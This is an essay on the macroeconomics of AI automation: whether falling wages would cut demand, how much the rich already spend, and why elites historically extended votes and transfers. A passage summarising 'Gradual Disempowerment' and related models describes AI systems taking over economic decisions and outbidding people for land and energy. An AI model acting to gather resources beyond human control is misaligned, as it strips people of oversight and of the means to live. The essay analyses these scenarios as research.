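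The history of lighting supports both sides of the debate over whether people will keep finding new things to want. The real price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people did not buy 40,000 times as much, so lighting became a tiny part of the economy. People spent the money they saved on other things, and the economy kept growing. Limited demand for each product reduces total spending only if people run out of new products to want, or if the people who want them can't afford them.

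### Does production create its own customers?

Say's law is the oldest objection to this argument. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, the economist Kotlikoff illustrates it with Joe, who makes shoes, and Sally, who makes pizza. Each can trade what they make for what the other makes. If they don't trade, Joe keeps the shoes and Sally keeps the pizza, so supply still equals demand. But if neither is sure the other will trade, both may give up and pick wild berries for a living. Supply then also equals demand, but both are poorer.

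Most of the economists who replied to the Citrini scenario in February 2026 relied on some form of this law. *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (Cingari, 2026) quotes Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research, who argued that production generates income and that whoever receives it is likely to spend it. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Albrecht, 2026) criticises the idea of "Ghost GDP" on the same grounds. If computers in North Dakota do the work of 10,000 office staff, someone owns the output and receives the revenue. Owners spend part of it, and the rest can finance investment, including the hundreds of billions of dollars technology companies are spending on data centres.

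The scenario contains a mistake. Total output is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so it cannot keep growing while all four fall, as the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) also points out. But output can still fall. If owners try to save more than firms want to invest, firms sell less and cut production. Incomes then fall until people save no more than firms invest, and the accounts balance at a lower level of output, as they did throughout the Great Depression.

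Albrecht therefore has to explain why output would not fall, and points to prices. When supply rises, prices drop and people buy more, which limits the spiral in the scenario. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It argues that AI companies can't earn billions from large numbers of new products unless most people can afford to buy a lot of them. Falling prices also make people's savings worth more, and attractive new products would tempt them to spend.

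However, lower prices do little for people who have lost their income unless they have savings, and the poorer half of American households own very little. Debts also stay the same when prices and pay fall, so mortgages become harder to repay. AI companies could still earn billions by selling to other firms, governments and the rich, so their revenue would not be evidence that most people could afford much.

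Another reply is comparative advantage. Albrecht imagines AI that is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. To provide the care a person gives in an hour, the AI must give up coding that would take a person ten hours. A person providing the same care gives up only one hour of coding, so people should do the caring and leave the coding to AI.

The example shows that people would still have useful work, but not that it would pay well. If an hour of AI time costs $20 and provides ten times as much care as an hour of a person's time, a human carer can't charge more than $2 an hour unless patients prefer a person. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall in such work, and total spending depends on how far they fall.

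Pay would hold up better if the computing power that runs AI were scarce and therefore expensive, as Citadel Securities expects. Replacing office workers would take far more computing power than firms use now, which would push up its price, and firms would keep their workers wherever AI cost more. This limit depends on how quickly companies can build data centres and power stations, so it may slow job losses more than prevent them.

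Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, objects that the scenario has no explicit model, so readers can't tell which assumptions cause the crash. He considers a crash unlikely and thinks governments would know how to counter one. That makes policy the main question, because the money owners save can lead either to new investment or to lower output.

### A slump or a boom

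Fornaro and Wolf (2026) present such a model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. Workers spend all their pay. The richest tenth own all the capital, and they save a larger part of their income as they grow richer because they value wealth for its own sake. AI increases the share of tasks that machines perform, which in this model equals capital's share of income. In the main example, this share rises from 40% to 43%, and the economy could eventually produce 10% more.

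Suppose the central bank leaves the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, where it was. Because workers spend everything they earn, all wages return to firms as sales, and owners' total income equals what owners themselves consume and invest. With the interest rate unchanged, nothing prompts them to do more of either, so their income stays at 40. That 40 is now 43% of output, so output must fall from 100 to 93. If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises to 110. The model's shares give these long-run results:

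| | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Slump, with the real interest rate unchanged | 93 | 53 | 40 |
| Boom, with full employment | 110 | 63 | 47 |

In the slump, workers bear the entire loss. Many firms sell less, possibly including some that automated, but owners as a group receive as much as before, though less than they would in the boom. This result is weaker than the claim that the rich would be ruined along with their customers, but it still gives owners a reason to want policies that keep people employed.

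The boom takes time. At first, firms invest heavily in new machines while workers consume less, because their share of income shrinks before output has grown much. Prices may also rise. Firms need fewer workers, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut cash pay, so real wages fall mainly through inflation. A central bank that refused to allow this inflation would have to accept unemployment instead.

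The interest rate that keeps everyone employed rises during the investment boom but later falls below its starting point, because workers receive a smaller share of income and spend less. Fornaro and Wolf also examine an economy in which safe bonds initially pay a real return of only 0.5%. In that case, full employment eventually requires a rate below zero. If the central bank cannot go that low, the economy enters a liquidity trap, in which weak demand discourages investment and keeps output below what the economy could produce.

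MacDonell does not think the United States is close to this point. In February 2026 he told Cingari that the economy was short of supply rather than demand, and that the Federal Reserve still had room to cut rates. Marginal Revolution questions whether a liquidity trap could coexist with rapid progress in AI, since a trap requires miserable prospects for both investment and consumption. Fornaro and Wolf partly agree, because people might expect faster growth and spend more in advance if AI sped up scientific discovery. They do not predict a slump, and they describe the numbers in their example as highly speculative.

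Their preferred remedy is an employment subsidy, paid for by a tax on owners, or an equivalent cut in taxes on labour. It lowers the cost of employing people, which reduces inflation, and it gives workers more to spend. In a slump, the extra sales also encourage firms to invest. At full employment, the subsidy discourages investment, because the central bank has to raise interest rates to offset workers' extra spending. A permanent subsidy could therefore slow growth.

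### When people save too little

Kotlikoff asks who will buy what robots produce. His answer, in a paper with Seth Benzell, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs called "Robots Are Us", involves people saving too little, whereas owners in the models above save too much. People in the paper's model work when young, save for retirement and spend everything when old. They either write software or provide personal services, which the paper represents as prayers.

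If an improvement makes software last longer, programmers earn more at first, and young people save more, which pays for new machines. But old software piles up, and new programmers compete with code written by people who have retired or died. Wages fall, so young people save less. Since their savings pay for the next generation's machines, the stock of capital shrinks and output can fall below its original level.

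In one simulation that aleximas describes, an improvement in software first raises national income by 7.8%, but income later falls to 4.2% below its starting point. Capital falls by 65% and wages by 25%. If people save much more of their income, the same improvement makes them permanently better off.

Say's law does not refute this argument, because output falls even though people buy everything the economy produces. Cutting interest rates to encourage spending would not help either, since the economy needs more saving. The weak point is the assumption that older people leave nothing behind, which Kotlikoff defends by pointing to the debts and environmental damage that older generations pass on. But if large fortunes keep compounding for decades, their owners supply plenty of capital. An economy can't have a shortage and a glut of saving at the same time, so anyone who warns of endless wealth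 accumulation has to rely on one of the other models.

The process would also be slow enough for governments and pension funds to react, since each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years. Kotlikoff reports that one journal after another rejected the paper as too conjectural.

### When demand does fall

Citadel Securities argues that a lasting fall in demand would require much faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of labour, no response from governments, almost no new investment to absorb savings, and no limit on computing power. These conditions are stricter than necessary for anything short of a collapse. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, a rise of three percentage points in the capital share is enough to cut output by 7%. The results differ because their example accounts for the central bank, which Citadel's list omits.

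A smaller fall in demand requires four conditions. Workers' total pay has to drop relative to what the economy can produce, which takes more than job losses in some occupations. Owners must be unwilling to consume or invest the difference at current interest rates. The central bank must fail to cut rates far enough, because it fears inflation or because rates are already close to zero. And governments must not make up the shortfall through transfers, employment subsidies or their own spending. If any of these conditions is not met, income can still shift from workers to owners, but total spending need not fall.

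Owners would end up poorer than they would have been without AI only if the lost sales were also large compared with the savings from automation. That is most likely if displaced workers recover little of their pay and AI remains fairly expensive.

The first condition does not yet hold in the United States. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (August 2026) found no widespread job displacement associated with AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Young workers earn less than older ones, so the loss of spending is probably still small.

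Investment has also been strong. In February, Citadel Securities put spending on AI equipment and buildings at $650 billion, or about 2% of national output. This is good evidence against a shortage of demand now, but weaker evidence against one in later years. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, investment supports demand while firms install the new technology, and the shortage appears after the investment boom ends.

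## Do high incomes depend on ordinary customers?

If ordinary households lost their pay, owners could stay rich only if somebody else, possibly the owners themselves, bought what the economy produced. National accounts divide buyers into four groups:

output = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

In 2024 consumption made up 67.9% of US output, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis series *Shares of gross domestic product*. Private investment, which covers new machinery, software, buildings and homes, was 18.0%, and government purchases were 17.2%. Net exports, which are sales to foreigners minus purchases from them, were about −3.1%.

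These shares can change quickly. Consumption reached 81.8% of output in 1932 because investment had collapsed, so a high share is not a sign of prosperity. It then fell from 71.9% in 1939 to 48.4% in 1944 as the government bought weapons. The war years show that an economy can run at full capacity for a while with much less consumer spending. But the arms factories needed workers, who earned good wages and saved what they couldn't spend under rationing. By 1946 consumption was back at 63.4%. In an economy that had automated those jobs, workers would not have built up those savings to spend later.

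Exports and government spending could replace only part of the lost consumption. One country can sell more to foreigners, but countries can't all do so at once, and many of them would lose jobs to AI. Governments can buy more or pay benefits, which count as consumption when people spend them. BEA put US government purchases at 17.1% of output in 2025. With few people earning wages, a large increase in either purchases or benefits would need taxes on owners or loans from them, so owners would be funding the spending on what their own companies sell. The other possible replacements are investment and the owners' own spending.

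### How much the rich already spend

The claim that the top tenth of earners account for about half of US consumer spending comes from Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) put the share at 49.2% for the second quarter of 2025, the highest since the data began in 1989. Moody's then changed its method to allow for taxes, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) gives the revised share for 2025 as 45.8%. An update from June 2026 covers the top fifth, households with incomes of about $200,000 a year or more. *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026) puts their share of spending at 60%. Their spending grew by 4% after inflation over the year to March, while everyone else's did not grow.

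In its Consumer Expenditure Survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households what they spend. By this measure, the top tenth accounted for 22.9% of spending in 2024, half of Moody's estimate.

Moody's estimates spending rather than observing it. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026) explains that Moody's uses Federal Reserve data on wealth and financial flows to estimate how much each income group saves, then counts the rest of the group's disposable income as spending. Any error in estimated saving or tax therefore becomes an error in spending. The economist Antoine Levy has pointed out that the top tenth receive only 30% to 37% of income after taxes and benefits, and that they save a larger share of it than other people do. Even at 37%, they would have to spend about 1.4 times their disposable income to account for 45.8% of spending, assuming that everyone else spent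 all of theirs. Some rich people do spend more than their income, by selling shares or borrowing against them, but it is implausible that the group as a whole does.

The survey, by contrast, tends to understate spending by the rich, because the richest households are the most reluctant to answer. Respondents also forget some of what they buy. The survey captures less than 60% of the consumption in the national accounts, partly because it leaves out items such as employer-paid healthcare. An experimental official measure adds the missing categories and still puts the top tenth's share of consumption at only 25.7% in 2023, slightly less than in 2000. But it relies on the same survey to divide much of the spending among households, so it may also understate what the very rich buy.

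The true share is therefore probably between a quarter and 45%. Zandi told Bloomberg, in an article that Advisor Perspectives republished, that the upward trend is more reliable than the level, but economists dispute the trend as well. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026) cites the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics' estimate that the wealthiest households' share has stayed near 40% for 25 years. Benjamin Hoham and Fang Yang of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that the top fifth's share rose only from 53% to 57% in three decades.

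How easily rich households could replace everyone else as customers depends on which estimate is closer. If the bottom four-fifths stopped spending, demand for output would fall by about 27% on Moody's figures and about 42% on the survey's. To make up for this alone, the top fifth would have to spend 1.7 or 2.6 times as much as now, respectively. These households may be slow to do so. Federal Reserve (2025) research found that households had begun to spend a smaller part of their wealth, which helps to explain why consumer spending recovered so weakly after the 2008 financial crisis.

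Many people in the top fifth are doctors, managers and programmers who live on pay rather than on what they own, and AI could take their jobs too. When the top fifth does a larger share of the spending, firms therefore depend less on cashiers and drivers as customers, but more on salaried professionals and the stock market. Hoham and Yang found something similar in a model. When spending is more concentrated, a temporary weakening of the job market does less harm and a fall in asset returns does more. Both effects were small, and a temporary weakening is much milder than the permanent loss of most jobs.

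### Which owners would lose

Owners receive money from ordinary households through sales, rents and loan repayments, and debt can turn a modest fall in this income into a large loss. For example, a landlord who collects $100,000 a year in rent and pays $60,000 in interest, tax and repairs keeps $40,000. If rents drop by 20% and those costs stay the same, the landlord keeps only $20,000. Banks are even more fragile. A bank that has lent $100 million might have $90 million from depositors and $10 million from its owners. If borrowers default on a tenth of the loans and the bank recovers half of what they owe, it loses $5 million, which is half of the owners' stake.

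Share prices can fall before any of this happens. In June 2026, US shares cost about 19 times companies' yearly earnings, according to Pringle, so buyers were paying mostly for profits many years ahead. If investors came to expect fewer customers in the 2030s, prices would fall at once, and even owners whose companies sell nothing to the public could lose money. The rich, who own most shares, would then probably spend less, which would reduce sales further. EconoFact's *The Economy and the Tenuously Resilient Consumer* (2026) describes Zandi's concern that spending by the rich already relies on rising share prices, with the gains concentrated in AI companies.

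How much each owner would lose depends on who pays them:

| Owners of | Who pays them | Likely effect of a large fall in ordinary pay |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and consumer brands | Households | Sales fall quickly, except for luxury goods |
| Rented homes | Tenants | Rents fall, but the owner's mortgage does not |
| Credit card debt and mortgages | Borrowers | Defaults use up the lender's capital |
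| Chips and data centres | AI and cloud companies | Little at first, but later sales depend on who buys AI services |
| Energy | Households, industry and data centres | Data centres may replace lost household demand |
| Land | Whoever uses it | Suburban plots lose value, while sites with power and water may gain |
| Arms manufacturers | Governments | Little, as long as governments can tax or borrow |

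Several of these industries were already moving in different directions in the third quarter of 2026. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while spending on home building fell at a rate of 3.3%. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that defence spending rose at a rate of 11.7% because of the war with Iran. Home building fell because mortgage rates rose by more than a percentage point in a year and data centres competed for construction workers. Lost wages did not cause the difference between industries, because unemployment was low. The figures therefore show that some owners can prosper while others struggle, but not what would happen if most people lost their income.

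An investor with a broad index fund owns both kinds of company, and may make money overall if gains in chips exceed losses in retail. Investors can also sell shares in shops and buy shares in power stations. But somebody has to buy the shares they sell, so owners as a group can't avoid the loss by trading.

### What the AI boom shows so far

AI investment is the best available test of whether spending by companies can stand in for spending by households. By Citadel Securities' estimate it equals only about 2% of US output, against the 27% to 42% that the bottom four-fifths of households buy. Its effect on growth is larger than its size suggests. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate* (2026) breaks this down:

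| Part of output | Contribution to growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Investment | +3.74 |
| Consumption | +2.78 |
| Government purchases | +0.97 |
| Net exports | −3.21 |

Investment added more to growth than consumption did, although it is about a quarter of the size. But the United States imports much of its computer equipment. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. The calculation leaves out data centre construction, which does create business for American builders. The investment boom is a real source of demand for the world as a whole, since one country's imports are another's exports, but it replaces few of the customers an American retailer loses.

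AI also supports consumption through share prices. In *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks*, Edwards (2026) reported in February that Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed nearly a fifth of US growth over the previous year to AI investment. The figure was about a third once Pantheon added what people spent because their technology shares had risen. Baker calculates that total pay rose only 0.6% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, far too little to explain consumption growing at a rate of 3.8%. Baker thinks people were saving less and, more importantly, that richer households were spending more because their shares had risen.

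Company profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). So profits can grow for at least some quarters while pay barely does, though this is a much milder case than profits growing while pay collapses. The growth in consumption may not last, since consumer spending stalled in September after adjusting for inflation, according to Lichtenberg's *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (2026).

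### How long investment can replace consumption

A firm builds a data centre because it expects to sell the output. Its customers may be other firms, but those firms also need buyers. The share of output that a country can invest without leaving machines idle therefore depends on how fast the economy grows:

investment share = capital needed per dollar of output × (growth rate + rate at which capital wears out)

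Suppose each dollar of yearly output needs $3 of capital, as in aleximas's example, and 5% of capital wears out each year. An economy that doesn't grow can invest 15% of its output, and one that grows by 3% a year can invest 24%. aleximas calculates that after a collapse of the labour share, roughly half of output would have to be invested. The economy would have to grow by almost 12% a year to invest that much.

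Growth of 12% a year is conceivable if robots can build more robots. But the half of output that isn't invested still needs buyers, and their purchases also have to grow by 12% a year. If growth slows to 3%, investment drops back to 24% of output, and owners or governments have to buy another quarter of everything the economy makes. If AI chips became such a large part of capital that it wore out at 15% a year, an economy could invest half its output even while growing by less than 2%. Most of that investment would only replace worn-out machines, and firms would keep paying for it only while sales covered the cost.

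Investment can therefore replace spending by many ordinary customers during a long period of fast growth. It cannot replace every final buyer unless owners keep adding machines because they want wealth or power for its own sake, or the machines themselves are the final users.

### Machines as customers

Economists normally treat people as consumers and machines as tools. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops the distinction. In this model, people and machines both use up goods to maintain or multiply themselves, and both supply work:

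goods used by people + goods used by machines = output of human work, machine work, and land or energy

Korinek's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business) compares machines absorbing electricity to people consuming food. The machines need not be conscious or want anything. If they produce at least as much as they use up, the economy can continue with no people in it. Before that point, in Korinek's model, each additional machine leaves fewer resources for people if machines are not very productive. More productive machines can support a larger human population, but land and energy remain scarce, and people could lose them to machines that earn more or save more patiently.

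*An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter by Hadfield and Koh (2025), surveys how AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision might change markets. It covers a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. The model combines standard market theory with evolutionary game theory, the study of which types of behaviour spread. In such an economy, machines that made more copies of themselves could spread even if no person wanted the copies. This disproves the claim that an economy must have human customers to function, but it does not show that an economy without them is likely or who would control one.

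Rich owners who hope to do without ordinary customers have to count on people keeping control of the machines. If people still own the machines, one company's AI buying computing power from another's is ordinary business spending, and the profits belong to shareholders. They can stop adding machines and spend the money on themselves whenever they like. If the machines control the resources, the shareholders lose out along with everyone else.

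*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets serve people because people do most of the work and most of the buying, and that AI could replace them in both roles. Competition would push firms to let AI decide what to buy, whom to hire and where to invest, since firms that insisted on human approval would be slower. In the milder outcome, people keep enough money to live well, but AI operations take up almost all economic activity. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy is growing fast.

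Rich people would be the last to be priced out. They could also demand dividends as long as courts enforced their rights as shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for owners to supervise it. This is a prediction, and they give no example of a company whose owners have lost control of its spending in this way. Data centres already compete with housing for workers and materials, but the bidders on both sides are still people.

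### A painful transition and a lasting state

The argument that high incomes depend on ordinary customers is strongest for the years of transition. Shopping centres, suburban houses and consumer loans depend on people with wages, and owners can't convert them into other assets, such as power stations, when those wages stop. Debts still fall due on the old schedule, and share prices adjust faster than companies do. During the Second World War, US industry switched from supplying consumers to supplying the government within about three years, but the government had guaranteed the orders. Without such a buyer, firms might wait for demand to appear before investing, and many owners could be ruined even if the economy eventually recovered.

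Once that adjustment was over, the remaining owners might need few ordinary customers. The accounting allows for an economy in which they own the mines, power stations, robots and AI systems that produce what they want, and trade with one another. Output might be lower than in an economy with a well-paid public, but it would need to supply far fewer people.

### How much owners would gain by sharing

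Owners might still support transfers if the extra sales repaid them. Suppose, as aleximas does, that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, owners spend 20 cents, and owners receive 40% of income. In a slump with idle factories, the government takes $1 from owners and gives it to workers. Spending initially rises by 70 cents, and as the people who receive that money spend part of it, the total rise in output reaches $1.84. Owners get 74 cents of this, so they end up 26 cents worse off, while workers gain $2.11, including the transfer.

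Owners do better if higher sales lead to more investment. If firms invest another 15 cents for each extra dollar they sell, then for each dollar of tax, output rises by $3.04 and owners get back $1.22. But at full employment, output can't rise to meet the extra spending, and owners lose the whole dollar. Self-interest can therefore justify generous support during a deep slump, but it gives owners no reason to continue it once the slump ends.

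Even in a slump, the owners who pay more tax may not be the ones who benefit. A supermarket chain gets its customers back, while a chip maker might pay more tax and sell hardly any more chips. The owners of AI, chip and energy companies have the least to lose from a poorer public, at least until share prices fall, and the most influence over how fast automation proceeds. Reich therefore appeals to the people this argument is least likely to persuade, the heads of AI companies, while retailers, landlords and banks have more reason to accept it.

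## Why have the rich agreed to share, and would they still if they needed few workers?

Owners who can do without ordinary people as customers may still need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. People can refuse to cooperate in each role, which gives them leverage. Strikers stop production and profits. A government that relies on wage taxes needs people who have jobs and are reasonably willing to pay. Generals need recruits who will fight, and politicians in a democracy need votes. The threat of revolt puts pressure even on rulers who hold no elections.

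Kulveit and colleagues also apply their argument about markets to states. Drawing on Charles Tilly's work, they argue that governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders. If this is why governments serve their citizens, a country that needed few workers or soldiers might treat most people worse.

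### The price of preventing a revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, set out to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Their answer is that the elites feared something worse. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, presents a simple version of the model. A rich minority governs and receives a share θ of national income, while the poor majority receives the rest, 1 − θ. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy, and the poor divide what is left. They gain from revolt if:

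1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ

The poor gain from a revolt when the share of income held by the rich exceeds the share that the revolt would destroy. If the rich hold 60% and a revolt would destroy half of all income, the poor would go from 40% of the original income to the 50% that remains. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) point out that the ruling group need not be the rich. It was the white minority in South Africa and, at times, the military in Argentina.

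The rich can try to prevent revolt by sharing. Suppose they are a tenth of the population and the government taxes all income at 40%, then pays the money out equally. The poor pay 16% of national income in tax and get back 36%, so their share rises from 40% to 60%, which is better than revolt. But people can organise a revolt only now and then, often during a war or a slump. Once the danger has passed, the rich have no reason to keep paying. Suppose that revolt is possible in any later year with probability q, and that people give each year 90% of the weight of the year before. A promise to pay only under threat is then worth the same to the poor as a constant share of:

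40% + 20% × (1 − 0.9 × (1 − q))

| What the rich offer | What it is worth to the poor | Better than a revolt worth 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | No |
| Transfers under threat, with revolt possible one year in ten | 44% | No |
| Transfers under threat, with revolt possible one year in two | 51% | Yes |
| The vote, which brings the same transfers every year | 60% | Yes |

Extending the vote to the poor averts revolt because it gives them a lasting legal power to set taxes, even when they can no longer threaten to revolt. It costs the rich more than transfers alone would, so they grant it only when the poor wouldn't believe a promise of transfers.

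Oddly, this theory predicts that where the poor are well organised and often able to revolt, they get transfers rather than the vote, because the constant threat makes the promise of future transfers credible. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

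Acemoglu and Robinson assume away one of the main obstacles to revolt. Each person would prefer to stay at home and let others take the risk, since everyone gains if the revolt succeeds. In their model, the rebels can deny a share of the proceeds to anyone who did not take part. Real rebels can rarely do that, so people may not revolt even when the condition θ > μ holds and they have a collective reason to.

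### What AI does to the calculation

Growiec and colleagues catalogue policies for redistributing income once machines can do every job better than people, but a catalogue doesn't explain whether a ruling group would choose any of them. Acemoglu and Robinson's model offers a way to think about it. AI would probably raise the share of income held by the rich. It could also raise the cost of revolt, as in this example:

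| | Share held by the rich | Share destroyed by revolt | Poor's income without revolt | Poor's income after revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| AI raises only the share of the rich | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| AI also raises the cost of revolt | 90% | 95% | 10% | 5% |

If AI's only effect were to make the rich richer, revolt would become far more attractive. But it would no longer be worthwhile if it would also destroy 95% of the economy. Destruction on that scale is conceivable if owners could erase their AI models or if the country depended on foreign chips. A low chance of success would discourage revolt in the same way. If a revolt would destroy half the economy but had only a one-in-ten chance of success, and failure left the rebels with nothing, their average payoff would also be 5% of the economy.

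AI might instead make revolt less damaging to the economy, because automated factories could keep running after their owners had fled. People with no income have little to lose, so in the model they gain from any revolt that leaves something to divide. The model therefore doesn't predict whether AI would make revolt more or less likely.

The theory that the rich share to prevent revolt suggests that sharing would become more expensive for them as AI increased their share of income. Suppose the poor can always threaten a revolt that would destroy half the economy and leave them the rest. If the rich hold 60% of national income before AI, they have to give up 10% of national income to make the poor as well off as a revolt would. If they hold 90% after AI, they have to give up 40%. If repression costs them 15%, they do better to share before AI and repress afterwards. Acemoglu finds a similar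 result for the vote, concluding that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality, because the poor have no reason to revolt in a very equal society and the rich would rather pay for repression in a very unequal one.

### Did fear of revolt win people the vote?

The Great Reform Act of 1832, the first of several laws that extended the vote in Britain, enlarged the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tests whether voters feared revolution too, using the Swing riots, an uprising of farm labourers that began in August 1830. It compares the number of riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies with how that constituency voted in 1831, when the election was in effect a referendum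 on reform.

Each additional riot raised pro-reform politicians' share of seats by about 0.47 percentage points. By this estimate, the riots alone would have lifted the average share from 42.9% in 1830 to 48.1%, but it actually rose to 56.6%. Other methods gave effects two to five times as large. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no measurable difference, and the number of local riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. The riots are therefore unlikely to have simply broken out in places that already favoured reform.

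However, the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The Act gave it to people with more property, who might otherwise have joined the rioters. Members of parliament also seem to have reacted differently from voters. Aidt and Franck's later study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), examines the vote of 22 March 1831, when the reform bill passed by 302 to 301. It finds that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role in persuading members, and that some backed the bill out of self-interest, because their counties would gain seats. Fear also played a part, since violence in towns had some influence, although violence in the countryside had none.

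Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested whether fear of revolution led governments to extend the vote in 12 western European countries from 1820 to 1938. They measured the threat by revolutions in other countries instead of local strikes and riots, because the same domestic quarrels can cause both unrest and reform. One more revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe raised the share of potential voters who could vote by just under two percentage points at first and by about 33 points in the long run. The long-run figure is less certain, because it depends heavily on the estimate of how long each change lasted. News of a revolution might also have encouraged reformers rather than frightened rulers, although Aidt and Jensen allow for countries copying one another's reforms. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*,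 report that threats of revolution prompted democratic reform in Africa as well.

Transfers do not always win the political support of the people who receive them. In the 1880s the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced public health insurance for workers to weaken the socialist party. Kersting (2025), in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, compared changes in the vote between areas more and less affected by the reform, and found that it helped the socialists, who had become more reformist and gained credibility on social policy. According to *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008), the party voted against all three of the main insurance laws, but by 1914 tens of thousands of workers and social democrats held positions in the insurance funds, labour courts and similar bodies. So although the insurance did not win over socialist voters, it may have made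 revolution less likely by giving their party a stake in the existing state.

Rulers have also shared wealth while keeping power. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland under a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Acemoglu and Robinson link both reforms to fear of communism and note that neither country became a democracy until much later.

How people used the vote is less clear. In Britain, taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. But Acemoglu describes the international evidence as mixed in his lectures. Democracies collect more tax, but they seem to reduce inequality only a little, if at all.

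### Other reasons to share

If the rich shared for reasons other than fear, the effect of AI on sharing depends on what those reasons were. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the British elite gained from a wider vote. In their account, politicians could no longer win by handing out favours once many people could vote, so they had to offer things that benefited everyone, such as clean water and sewers, which the rich also needed in crowded industrial cities. Rich people would still want protection from disease after automation, but they might find it easier to live apart from everyone else.

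Oded Galor and Omer Moav proposed that owners of capital supported mass education, and perhaps wider voting rights, because skilled workers made their capital more profitable. Owners would lose this reason if AI replaced skilled workers.

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that the demand for democracy came from newly wealthy groups, such as industrialists, who wanted protection from a state that landowners controlled. On this view, high income inequality can favour democracy, because it may be a sign that a new class has become rich without gaining political power. If they are right, the founders of AI companies might press for limits on what governments can do to them, but would have no particular reason to share their money with the poor.

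Acemoglu and Robinson reject the alternative explanation that parties extended the vote to win elections. The Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and lost the election the following year. It increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns but by only 45% in the counties, where most Conservative supporters lived. That would be a strange choice for a party seeking votes, though the Conservatives may have miscalculated. There is good evidence that fear of revolt contributed to reform, but it doesn't show that fear was the only cause or that elites would share nothing without it.

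### If people lose their leverage

The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is named after the "resource curse" that is often thought to affect countries rich in oil and other resources. States and companies now pay for schooling, health and decent wages partly because they benefit from productive people. Drago and Laine argue that if AI did the work, powerful organisations would lose their incentive to invest in people and would stop doing so. Power would then depend on land, capital, natural resources and control over AI.

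AI would weaken some kinds of leverage more than others:

| Source of leverage | How AI could weaken it | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Firms replace the strikers | Jobs where customers or the law require a person |
| Taxes on wages | Governments tax AI profits instead | Little, if most people have no earnings |
| Military service | Drones and software replace soldiers and police | The refusal of the people who run them |
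| Votes | Owners have more money for lobbying and campaigns | One vote for each adult |
| Threat of revolt | Surveillance detects it early | Sudden protests too large to contain |

Most people could lose influence even without mass unemployment, the Nobel laureate Roger Myerson argues in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026). Motors replaced muscles and electricity carried information, so twentieth-century organisations needed many more educated people to process that information. Myerson thinks the growth of this middle class may have helped democracy to spread. He observes that the pandemic divided workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home over the internet, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. AI can do the networkers' jobs, so it could push people back into local work and leave larger organisations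 run by fewer people.

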